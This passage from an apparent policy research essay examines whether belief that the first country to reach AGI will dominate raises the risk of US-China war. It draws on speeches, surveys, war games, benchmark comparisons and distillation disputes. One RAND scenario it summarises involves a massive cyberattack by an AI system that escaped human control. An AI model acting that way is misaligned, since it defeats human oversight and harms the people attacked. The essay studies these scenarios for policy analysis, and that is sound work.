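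The newsletter Globalrealist sees the phrase as a form of pressure. In its reading, Xi accepts that a rising China and an established America risk conflict but denies that war must follow. He leaves Washington to make the changes that would prevent war, while China can keep growing stronger. The newsletter points out that the question in May came with a warning about Taiwan.

All of these readings could be right, because one sentence can reassure investors, warn a president and put pressure on American public opinion. But the words are poor evidence of whether Xi expects war. A leader who wanted peace would say that the trap can be overcome, and so would one who expected war and wanted his rival to relax. Regular military talks would be better evidence, because a government planning an attack would hurt its chances by giving its rival an accurate picture of its forces.

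Xi's repeated denials that war is inevitable could unintentionally remind listeners of the claim that it might be, and of Allison's count of twelve wars in sixteen rivalries. The theme of inevitable war that Mommsen traced in Germany also spread through repetition, although Xi repeats the idea to reject it.

### What surveys can add

Surveys can show how widely people outside government hold such beliefs, although the questions in many of them relate only indirectly to war. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who on average gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would then become more than ten times faster within five years. Forty per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would appear by 2043.

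These answers support one part of the dominance doctrine, the expectation of very rapid progress. They do not show that the experts expected one country to keep the gains or expected a war. An engineer could predict explosive progress and still think the technology would spread within months. The survey is also old by the standards of the field, and many experts have since moved their forecasts earlier.

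The American public seems less enthusiastic about the AI race than the president is in his speeches. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll reported by ChinaTechNews, 61 per cent of Americans, and 54 per cent of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their community. This suggests that many voters are unwilling to accept some of the race's burdens, though they may still want to beat China.

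In October 2024, Chatham House and Aspen Digital brought together more than 50 senior British and American officials and advisers to discuss what people mean by an AI race. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025) describes the meetings. The organisers chose the guests to improve the discussion, so the meetings cannot show what share of officials believe that the first country to build AGI will dominate.

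Even a careful survey of officials would have trouble measuring the belief that matters most, which is how likely war seems to the few people who would decide on an attack. They have strong reasons not to tell a pollster, and many Chinese respondents would also hesitate to contradict Xi's public position. An anonymous survey might still measure how advisers rank the dangers, and repeating it after a major AI breakthrough would show whether their views had changed.

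### How companies spread the story

In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim argue that technology companies did much to persuade Washington that it was in a race with China. Liu's article in Transformer presents much of their evidence.

Technology companies began using competition with China as an argument soon after China published its 2017 AI plan. That year Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked the government for billions of dollars so OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

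Defence companies used the same argument to sell to the Pentagon, whose budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that puts new technology into its armed forces fastest "wins". Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired a national commission that in 2021 called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. He and Wang later wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks.

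After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a stronger version of the story spread among Biden's officials, in which AGI would come soon and suddenly and whoever reached it first would keep the advantage. Liu attributes part of its influence to research groups and fellowships, several with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and to officials who moved between those groups and the White House.

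Companies have since used the race as an argument against regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice on Trump's Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied each of its proposals, including looser copyright rules, to the rivalry. Rendall and colleagues note that in August 2026 Zuckerberg again called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow rivals.

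Anthropic has used the danger from China to argue for stricter chip controls, while Nvidia has used competition with China to argue for looser ones. The story is therefore a popular argument that companies can use to support almost any request, rather than one industry's plan. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that talk of an arms race wins American companies government support and makes the present path of AI look inevitable.

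This evidence shows that companies repeated the race story and often gained from it. It is weaker evidence that they changed officials' minds, since China's 2017 plan caused the first alarm and American officials already had reasons to distrust Beijing. Liu accepts that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. She also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so the critics of the race story and some of its promoters have shared a funder.

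Supporters of the story reply that a claim can be true even if someone profits from it. Amodei warns that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Sacks took R1 as proof that American companies could not afford heavy regulation. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. These replies give much stronger support to the claim that China is a capable competitor than to the claims that it is racing for superintelligence or that the first country to get there would stay ahead.

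Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledges that AI might at some point let the leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote from *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. But he objects to treating the race as an established fact, because doing so may create it. He had made part of this argument with Cave in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018), where they warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict.

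There is some evidence that American rhetoric affects debate in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the same effect in *Beyond the AI Race*. She argues that belief in rivalry leads officials to interpret defensive steps as offensive, and that when trust is low, a government could mistake an AI system's malfunction for an attack.

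### Public words and private beliefs

A leader who says that AI will decide the future may believe it, or may be trying to win a larger budget, unnerve a rival or get favourable press. Historians learned what Moltke thought about war partly from private records, and he spoke much more bluntly to the Kaiser than the German government did to the public. The history of nuclear weapons also suggests that neither public statements nor public silence is a reliable guide to what a government is considering. Matthews, the US navy secretary, spoke publicly of a war that was not government policy, while Kennedy secretly pursued his interest in attacking China's nuclear programme.

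Private remarks about AI are scarce, and they can mislead too. Altman made his claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project to intelligence officials, and at least one of them thought he was only asking for money. Stronger evidence comes from Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China, and that the officials aimed to keep it from winning in AI. The officials had said similar things in public, and they had restricted chip sales even though this cost American companies money. That makes it likely that they believed much of what they said, though not that they considered AI worth a war.

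What the companies tell investors is further evidence of their beliefs, since investors can sue over false statements. In a pitch document reported by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". But the document may overstate what Anthropic believed, because investors also like to hear that a company will win.

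Trump's beliefs are harder to judge. He has told reporters, his followers and technology executives that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests either conviction or a slogan he likes. His administration's interest in selling American technology abroad fits a belief in commercial advantage better than a belief that AGI will be decisive. An intelligence analyst in Beijing would have to weigh all this before telling Xi what Trump means. The analyst could normally offer several interpretations, but Xi might ask for only one during a crisis over Taiwan.

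## Exercises and experiments on how beliefs change choices

Even a full record of leaders' beliefs would not show how those beliefs affect their choices, so researchers put people into invented crises and watch what they choose. In some studies the players bring their own beliefs, so a link between belief and choice may have another cause. In others, researchers randomly assign the information players get, so a large difference between the groups is very probably caused by that information. The main exercises on AGI rely on players' own beliefs, while the best controlled test is about cyberweapons in a nuclear crisis.

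### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise in which participants advise an American president. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American AI company claims to have crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support. Participants have to judge how far to believe each claim.

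Exercises in this series last two hours and need no preparation, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in a companion report of the same name. RAND chooses ten to sixteen participants based on their careers and knowledge. They discuss the crisis, and a facilitator acting as national security adviser asks for their recommendations.

In Two Moonshots, participants who thought that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage urged a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views on that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable in a crisis. Participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

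The usual process, though slow, lets officials from several departments object that the intelligence is thin. Schub found that leaders and advisers are most often overconfident when diplomats have no say. Belief in a first-mover advantage could therefore lead a government to skip the meetings most likely to correct that belief.

RAND did not assign the beliefs, so the exercise shows only a correlation between beliefs and choices. Someone who already distrusts China may both expect it to exploit AGI and favour tough measures. Someone who wants a large government programme may adopt the belief that best justifies one, as AI companies have sometimes seemed to do. Six runs of the usual size would involve 60 to 96 people, but people in the same room influence one another, and there would be only six separate conversations.

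RAND could turn the exercise into an experiment quite easily. Half the rooms, chosen at random, would read an intelligence assessment that the first country to reach AGI would stay ahead for a decade. The other half would read that a rival would catch up within a year. If 60 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second recommended an aggressive course, RAND would need about 84 rooms in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Girven, describing the series for RAND, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios, or about six for each. But RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, so it could run 84.

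In the four runs of another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, participants faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Smith and colleagues report that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system that had escaped human control. They learned that AI was responsible only in the second turn. A president who expected war with China might assign blame sooner.

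### When the runner-up attacks

Other games put players on both sides of the race. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. Both teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring enormous power. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The game cannot show how much the belief contributed to the risk of an invasion, because no team played without it and the moderator decided how the odds had changed.

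The longest record of such games comes from Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had eight to twelve players, in teams representing the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. Teams decide in secret or in public how to spend their research effort and which policies to pursue, and a facilitator works out the results, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", roughly AGI or beyond.

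In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching its goal. In a typical case, China and Tencent learned what Alphabet was doing and launched a joint cyber operation to halt the work or steal it. A few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to take control of chip production.

The three facilitators think the runner-up felt justified because no treaty protected its independence after the winner deployed its system. This is a commitment problem, which the players seem to have recognised without any theory. Running the games made the facilitators much more worried about a war over AI. They came to think that an agreement letting both democratic and non-democratic governments survive was essential. However, in the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to build the technology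 jointly, at least one team usually cheated.

Other results are less alarming. When players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, they often negotiated near the end of the race, though usually too hurriedly to succeed. More than one team often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, so players who attacked to stop a single winner were sometimes acting on an expectation that turned out to be wrong.

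The rules may explain some of the attacks. Teams have victory conditions, the game leads up to a world-changing technology, and play stops soon after someone builds it. A team that attacks in the last turn avoids the consequences of retaliation, which a real government would face. In almost every game, the facilitators offered teams the chance to delay their most advanced system because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Many of the players already knew about AI safety concerns, so the wish to win seems to have outweighed their own opinions.

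The evidence also comes mostly from the memories of three people who designed the game, compared notes while running it and then wrote the study. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they give no rate for attacks by the runner-up beyond "quite a few". The study had no comparison group that expected AI to bring only a modest advantage, so it can't show how many of those attacks came from the belief in a decisive one.

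One of their observations fits Debs and Monteiro's argument about hidden programmes. Players could build conventional military strength only in the open but could build cyber power in secret, and the secret build-up seemed to make the games less stable.

### A secret weapon in a nuclear crisis

Unlike the AGI exercises, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) ran the same crisis with 115 teams, 580 players in all, and randomly chose which teams would have a secret advantage.

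Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. A neighbour of equal strength had stirred up a revolt in a border region and declared the region its own. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. Some teams learned that they had a cyberweapon that was highly likely to stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, though nobody knew how long it would keep working. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. For the other teams, either both countries had the weapon or neither did.

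| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the cyberweapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyberweapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did (about nine or ten teams), and all of them had the cyberweapon. If half the teams had the cyberweapon and it made no difference, the chance that nine nuclear attacks would all come from that half is about one in 500. Because the researchers assigned the cyberweapon at random, having it very likely caused some of the attacks.

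The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent amounts to about three teams, which could easily be luck. The gap in alerts in the first scenario could easily be luck too, since chance alone would produce one that large about a fifth of the time.

Contrary to the theory of preemption, teams with a weakness did not rush to fire their missiles while they could. Among players on teams with only the weakness, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the weakness made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, often because they doubted their own weapons would work. In the written plans, no team gave fear for its command network as a reason for a nuclear attack.

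Some teams with the weakness showed fear in a subtler way. They gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or handed the decision to an automatic system, so that a cyberattack could not disarm them. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighbour successfully attacked the command network, even if it had not launched a nuclear strike. This resembles the overly sensitive warning system in Schelling's model.

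Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence for the aggression of teams with the cyberweapon. They described the weapon and the weakness in nearly the same cautious wording, yet players trusted the weapon more than they feared the weakness. In the second scenario, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without a cyberweapon included one in their plans anyway. The overconfidence explanation is weaker than the main result, because the researchers randomised which teams had the weapon but not how much they trusted it. It may also be reasonable for a team to rely on a weapon after reading that it will probably work.

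The game also had no live opponent to respond to teams' plans, so it could not test how one side's fear increases the other's. The researchers deliberately made the cyberweapon stronger than any a country is likely to have, unless its rival had a very centralised command network with few backups. Schneider (2026) has since made that condition central to her argument. She thinks relying on a few crucial nodes gives an enemy reason to escalate deliberately, while complicated and entangled networks make accidents more likely.

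The experiment is relevant to the advantage of striking first with AI, not to the advantage of building it first. An AI system that could find submarines or break into a command network would give a government something like the players' cyberweapon, and the same worry that it might soon stop working. If the result carries over, the country leading in AI could be more likely than its rival to attack in a crisis, and the rival more likely to give its commanders launch authority. Burdette and Demelash, reasoning about motives, also thought an AI monopolist was more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent a monopoly.

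Merely knowing about a rival's AI may have little effect. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports randomised crisis games held in early 2023 with players experienced in national security. The researchers varied what players knew about the rival's AI, and this made no observable difference to the players' strategies. The result agrees with Schneider and colleagues' finding that teams reacted more to their own capabilities than to the other side's. But the military AI people had in mind in early 2023 was much less frightening than superintelligence, and games with few teams can miss an effect.

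### Survey and laboratory experiments

Surveys reach far more people than war games but get only a few minutes' thought from each. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013) tested how beliefs about a country's intentions affect support for attacking it. They described a country about to build its first nuclear bomb and asked national samples in Britain and the United States whether they would support bombing its nuclear sites. They told some respondents, chosen at random, that the country was a democracy and told the others that it was not.

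Support for the strike was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain, and about 11 points lower in the United States, when the country with the bomb was a democracy than when it was not. The bomb was the same in both versions, so the difference came from what respondents inferred about the country. They thought a democracy was less likely to threaten them, and they had stronger moral objections to attacking one. This experimental result is consistent with Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that states more often attack, or consider attacking, the nuclear programmes of highly autocratic rivals. It also suggests that Americans would view a British lead in AI more favourably than a Chinese lead of the same size.

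An effect of 11 or 13 points is large for a single sentence in a survey, but many respondents would still support bombing a democracy, and many would not support bombing a dictatorship. In the threshold formula for preventive war, a belief about regime type would change q, the expected chance of a later war, but not the decline in power.

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Dustin Tingley (2011) varied something closer to the power shift itself. Players in a laboratory divided money while their bargaining strength changed, and Tingley also varied how likely the game was to continue. They reached fewer efficient bargains when the game was more likely to continue, because a player about to become weaker had more to lose from a long future in a weak position. This contrasts with the usual pattern, in which people co-operate more when they expect to meet again. The players' earnings depended on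 their choices, but the stakes were tiny compared with those of a war.

Tingley's result supports Powell's account of why declining states fight. It also complicates the hope that the United States and China will behave well because they must live with each other for a long time. If one of them expects a lasting decline, a longer future increases what it expects to lose.

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran matching survey experiments with the public in China and the United States. In both countries they found signs of the thinking behind the security dilemma, in which people see their own side's military moves as defensive and fail to realise how threatening they look to the other side. Asking people to imagine the dispute from the rival's point of view helped less than many scholars had assumed, and it could backfire when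 people saw the rival's goals as a threat to their own identity or aims. For example, an American who tries to think like a Chinese planner may end up seeing the planner as more dangerous.

The experiments in this group changed beliefs about a rival's government, motives or future strength. None of them told people that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest, or that war was certain, and then measured whether they became more willing to attack. A survey could do this cheaply, and varying both statements at once would show whether the two beliefs are more dangerous together than separately, as the models in earlier sections imply.

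### How far players resemble leaders

Many players in these games know the subject. Of Schneider and colleagues' players, 27 per cent had worked in government and 16 per cent were nuclear specialists. Some games include officeholders. In July 2026, members of Congress played in a CSIS exercise and weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

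Ordinary people may also be better stand-ins for political elites than they seem. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments tested on both political elites and the general public. He concluded that political scientists had exaggerated how differently the two groups make decisions. But his comparison covers many kinds of political choice, and very few resemble an order to start a war.

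Players in these games don't have to live with the result, which could make them reckless. It could also make them unusually careful, since colleagues are watching and a nuclear attack would look bad in the discussion afterwards. Schelling, who ran such games during the Cold War, recalled that participants came to treat the crisis as something that was or could be real. On some of Schneider and colleagues' teams, players took their roles seriously enough to restrain one another. One player reported that his side had overruled him and removed him as head of government for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

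Unlike a player, a president may also have promised voters to win the AI race or have known the rival leader for years, and he can ask for more intelligence and wait for it. But he may be exhausted after three weeks of crisis, while a player finishes in three hours.

For these reasons the differences between groups are more trustworthy than the rates. The 21 per cent figure does not mean that one president in five would use nuclear weapons if he had a good cyberweapon. But if such a weapon pushes presidents and players in the same direction, the finding that it makes attack more likely applies to presidents too, even if they are more or less cautious than players. That assumption is plausible but untested.

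Simulations in which language models replace human players test the models rather than leaders. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes one such simulation, a border dispute between two nuclear powers.

The participants in these studies are weaker substitutes for Chinese leaders than for American ones. RAND's participants advise an American president. Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, so the players who attacked Alphabet on China's behalf were mostly guessing how Chinese leaders think. Schneider and colleagues also held no sessions in China, and 71 per cent of their players were American. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek questioned members of the public in China, but the officials who would advise Xi in a crisis are much harder to recruit.

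## How large, lasting and usable an AI lead would be

People who believe in a decisive AI advantage assume that one country's AI will be far ahead of its rivals', that the lead will last, and that the country's armed forces can use it to defeat or disarm an enemy. Researchers can measure the size and duration of today's leads by testing models, but they can judge the military value of a lead only indirectly, from recent wars and from what an attacker would have to do to destroy a nuclear arsenal.

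### Counting the months

Testers usually express a lead in months. They find an older American model that performs about as well as the newest Chinese one and count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many tests. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

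CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the gap at about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined by then. Its method comes from the statistics of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

On CAISI's published scale, a model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by about ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

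DeepSeek's own tests implied a gap of only two months. DeepSeek chose which results to report, while CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included two that are not public. On a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and a test on which both models score 90 per cent or more leaves little room for a gap to appear.

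This may partly explain why percentage comparisons look so close. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), it had fallen to 2.7 per cent, although private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States.

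Another useful measure is the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. It shows how long a developer has a capability before any government with enough chips can have something similar. Epoch AI estimated that this gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares results on 17 tests, again found that the size of the gap depends on whether the test questions are public.

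| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 |
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 2 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking skills | 4 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 |
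| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 |

Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the two kinds of gap are partly based on the same companies. All the estimates compare only released models. A company can use a stronger model internally for months before releasing it, and the table leaves out that time because outsiders can't measure it.

### How the lead seemed to vanish and return

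In the second half of 2026, the reported gap between American and Chinese AI changed faster than the models themselves. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of web-page coding. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials had until then taken comfort in estimates of a gap of six to 12 months.

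A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a very different impression. The two institutes asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

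In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) call AI "spiky" when it has extraordinary ability in a narrow area. An average gap of seven months between leader and follower can hide a skill in which the follower cannot yet complete the last step, and a military planner might care only about that skill.

Press accounts of the gap between US and Chinese AI changed through the autumn of 2026. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reported that China was closing the gap. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months.

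By early December the best Chinese model ranked twelfth on the tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, scoring 47 points against the leader's 65. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, points out that the same model had ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October. The new tests include more private questions and more long tasks in software and science. Qi thinks they are fairer because they measure work that matters.

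An official who relied on the October newspaper and the December ranking could conclude that the United States had pulled far ahead in eight weeks, when much of the change came from a new exam. A government that thinks its window is closing would need to distinguish a real gain from a change in the test. If it is choosing between attacking now and attacking in six months, a six-month uncertainty in the estimate is as long as the delay it is considering.

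### Copying, theft and distillation

AI is easier for rivals to copy than an aircraft carrier. They can do this through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. Qi explains that this suits AI agents that write software because a copier gains more from the record of how the strong model read the program, found the fault, ran tests and corrected its mistakes than from the finished code. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described distillation as one way for Chinese companies to make up for their shortage of computing power.

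Anthropic said in February 2026 that teams linked to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It reported a larger operation in September. These are Anthropic's own attributions, and Qi notes that the Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details, so outsiders cannot say how much of their progress came from copying. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as widely accepted in the industry.

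The Decoder, a technology news site, argues that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the American accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. Distillation could explain the weak results because safeguards on the public versions of American models block many requests for hacking help, so a copier would collect few good examples. But Moonshot may instead have trained its model less on hacking.

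Smuggling may help too. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that American officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on banned Nvidia chips. DeepSeek named the chips it used for the previous version but not for V4.

Stealing a leading model would be faster still, because the thief would gain the whole lead at once, but he would need chips to run it. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Chinese executives at a conference in Beijing said American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than China's. With a tenth of the chips, China could run only a tenth as many copies of the same model as the United States. The head of Alibaba's model series put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20 per cent.

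Secrecy can also fail without theft, because other people can have the same idea. Pruet and colleagues give the example of public-key cryptography, the method behind secure internet payments. British intelligence discovered it and kept it secret, but other researchers discovered and published it some years later.

Distillation shortens a lead but cannot alone put a follower in front, since it can't copy a model that does not exist yet. It also gives a worried government an alternative to attacking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now work together to block distillation. Qi argues that better American models used to make better teachers for Chinese companies, and that this link is weakening. If the blocking works, it will lengthen the American lead and remove one of China's less drastic alternatives to sabotage.

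### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest evidence for a growing lead is that AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November and based partly on internal company data, estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR thinks most of the speedup probably came from AI doing part of the research, though it could not rule out other causes. Anthropic withheld from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

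METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) found that the company's report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI did all of it.

METR also found in November that the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete on its own was doubling about every 3.6 months, down from every seven. A seven-month lead therefore now means that the leader's AI can handle tasks nearly four times as long as the follower's, compared with twice as long at the older rate.

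The gap may also grow in calendar time, depending on whether and when the follower speeds up. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and its pace rises to 1.9 times the old rate. If the follower never speeds up, after a year it is behind by almost 18 months of work at the old rate, because the leader has gained another 0.9 months in each of the 12. If the follower gets the same boost seven months later, it stays seven months behind, although each of those months now represents nearly twice as much progress.

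Nobody has published a measurement like METR's for a Chinese company, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth. Chinese engineers can already use capable coding agents, including open ones that trail the frontier by only a few months. Qi worries that American companies will keep their best research tools to themselves, but he writes that there is not yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in speed.

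Faster research at one company also falls well short of the runaway improvement that the dominance doctrine predicts. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that part instant, they work only twice as fast until AI helps with the other half. Large experiments also need chips, which take time to make and install. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled what the rise in Anthropic's code output implies about the speed of its research, but some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

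Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which allows models to be trained automatically. Military planning offers few such checks. For example, a computer cannot check a forecast of how an enemy general will react until he has reacted.

### Why a lead is hard to use in war

Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that people overestimate what the first army with AGI could do. Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AGI to help commanders make better and faster decisions, but sees limits to both improvements.

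Better decisions help less against an unpredictable enemy. If a defender can guard only one of two mountain passes and chooses by tossing a coin, even the cleverest attacker will meet the defenders half the time. Weisiger adds that the great feats of generalship were gambles. In 1940 Germany fooled the Allies about where its main attack would come and sent its tanks through the Ardennes forest. If French and British commanders had understood sooner, they could have cut the German army off. An AGI might have identified the best gamble available, but that gamble could still have failed.

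Enemy countermeasures limit what speed can achieve. In Ukraine, each advance in drones has led the other side to invest in jamming equipment and simple netting. Firepower is so heavy that no system survives long at the front, so an army with superb AI would still depend on how fast its factories could replace losses. Cyberattacks have also done less than people feared. Russia had every reason to use all its hacking skill against Ukraine but has not disabled Ukrainian society.

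Fearon describes a similar delay before the fighting starts. A brilliant idea for a drone swarm becomes a weapon only after people build factories, make thousands of small decisions and retrain the units that will use it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared an army unable to absorb AI to a person sitting at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

A lead survives slow adoption if both sides are equally slow. If the American and Chinese armies both took three years to adopt a new system, the Americans would still have it seven months earlier. But if the Chinese army took only two years, it would have the system five months before the Americans. The speed of adoption can therefore matter more than the date of invention, and Mueller's suggestion that China might be content to follow closely would make military sense.

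Recent wars also show where a lead helps. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russia's advance. Weisiger thinks the Iraq War had already shown that an unprepared army should not fight an elite one in the open, and he expects AI to widen the gap between such armies. He expects real but smaller gains against another advanced army. Fearon allows that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A lead of that kind might decide who controls Taiwan without letting anyone dominate the world.

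More generally, Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defender when a state tries to seize territory, because attackers have to cross open ground while sensors and accurate weapons improve. A conqueror would then have to govern the territory. More military power would not have let the United States impose the governments it wanted in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Weisiger suspects that people wary of AI propaganda would resist an occupier even harder.

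But his evidence comes from wars that people planned and fought. He wrote in 2025 that AI still made surprising basic errors, and models have improved a lot since. AGI that ran both the factories and the drones might also remove some of the delays his argument relies on.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

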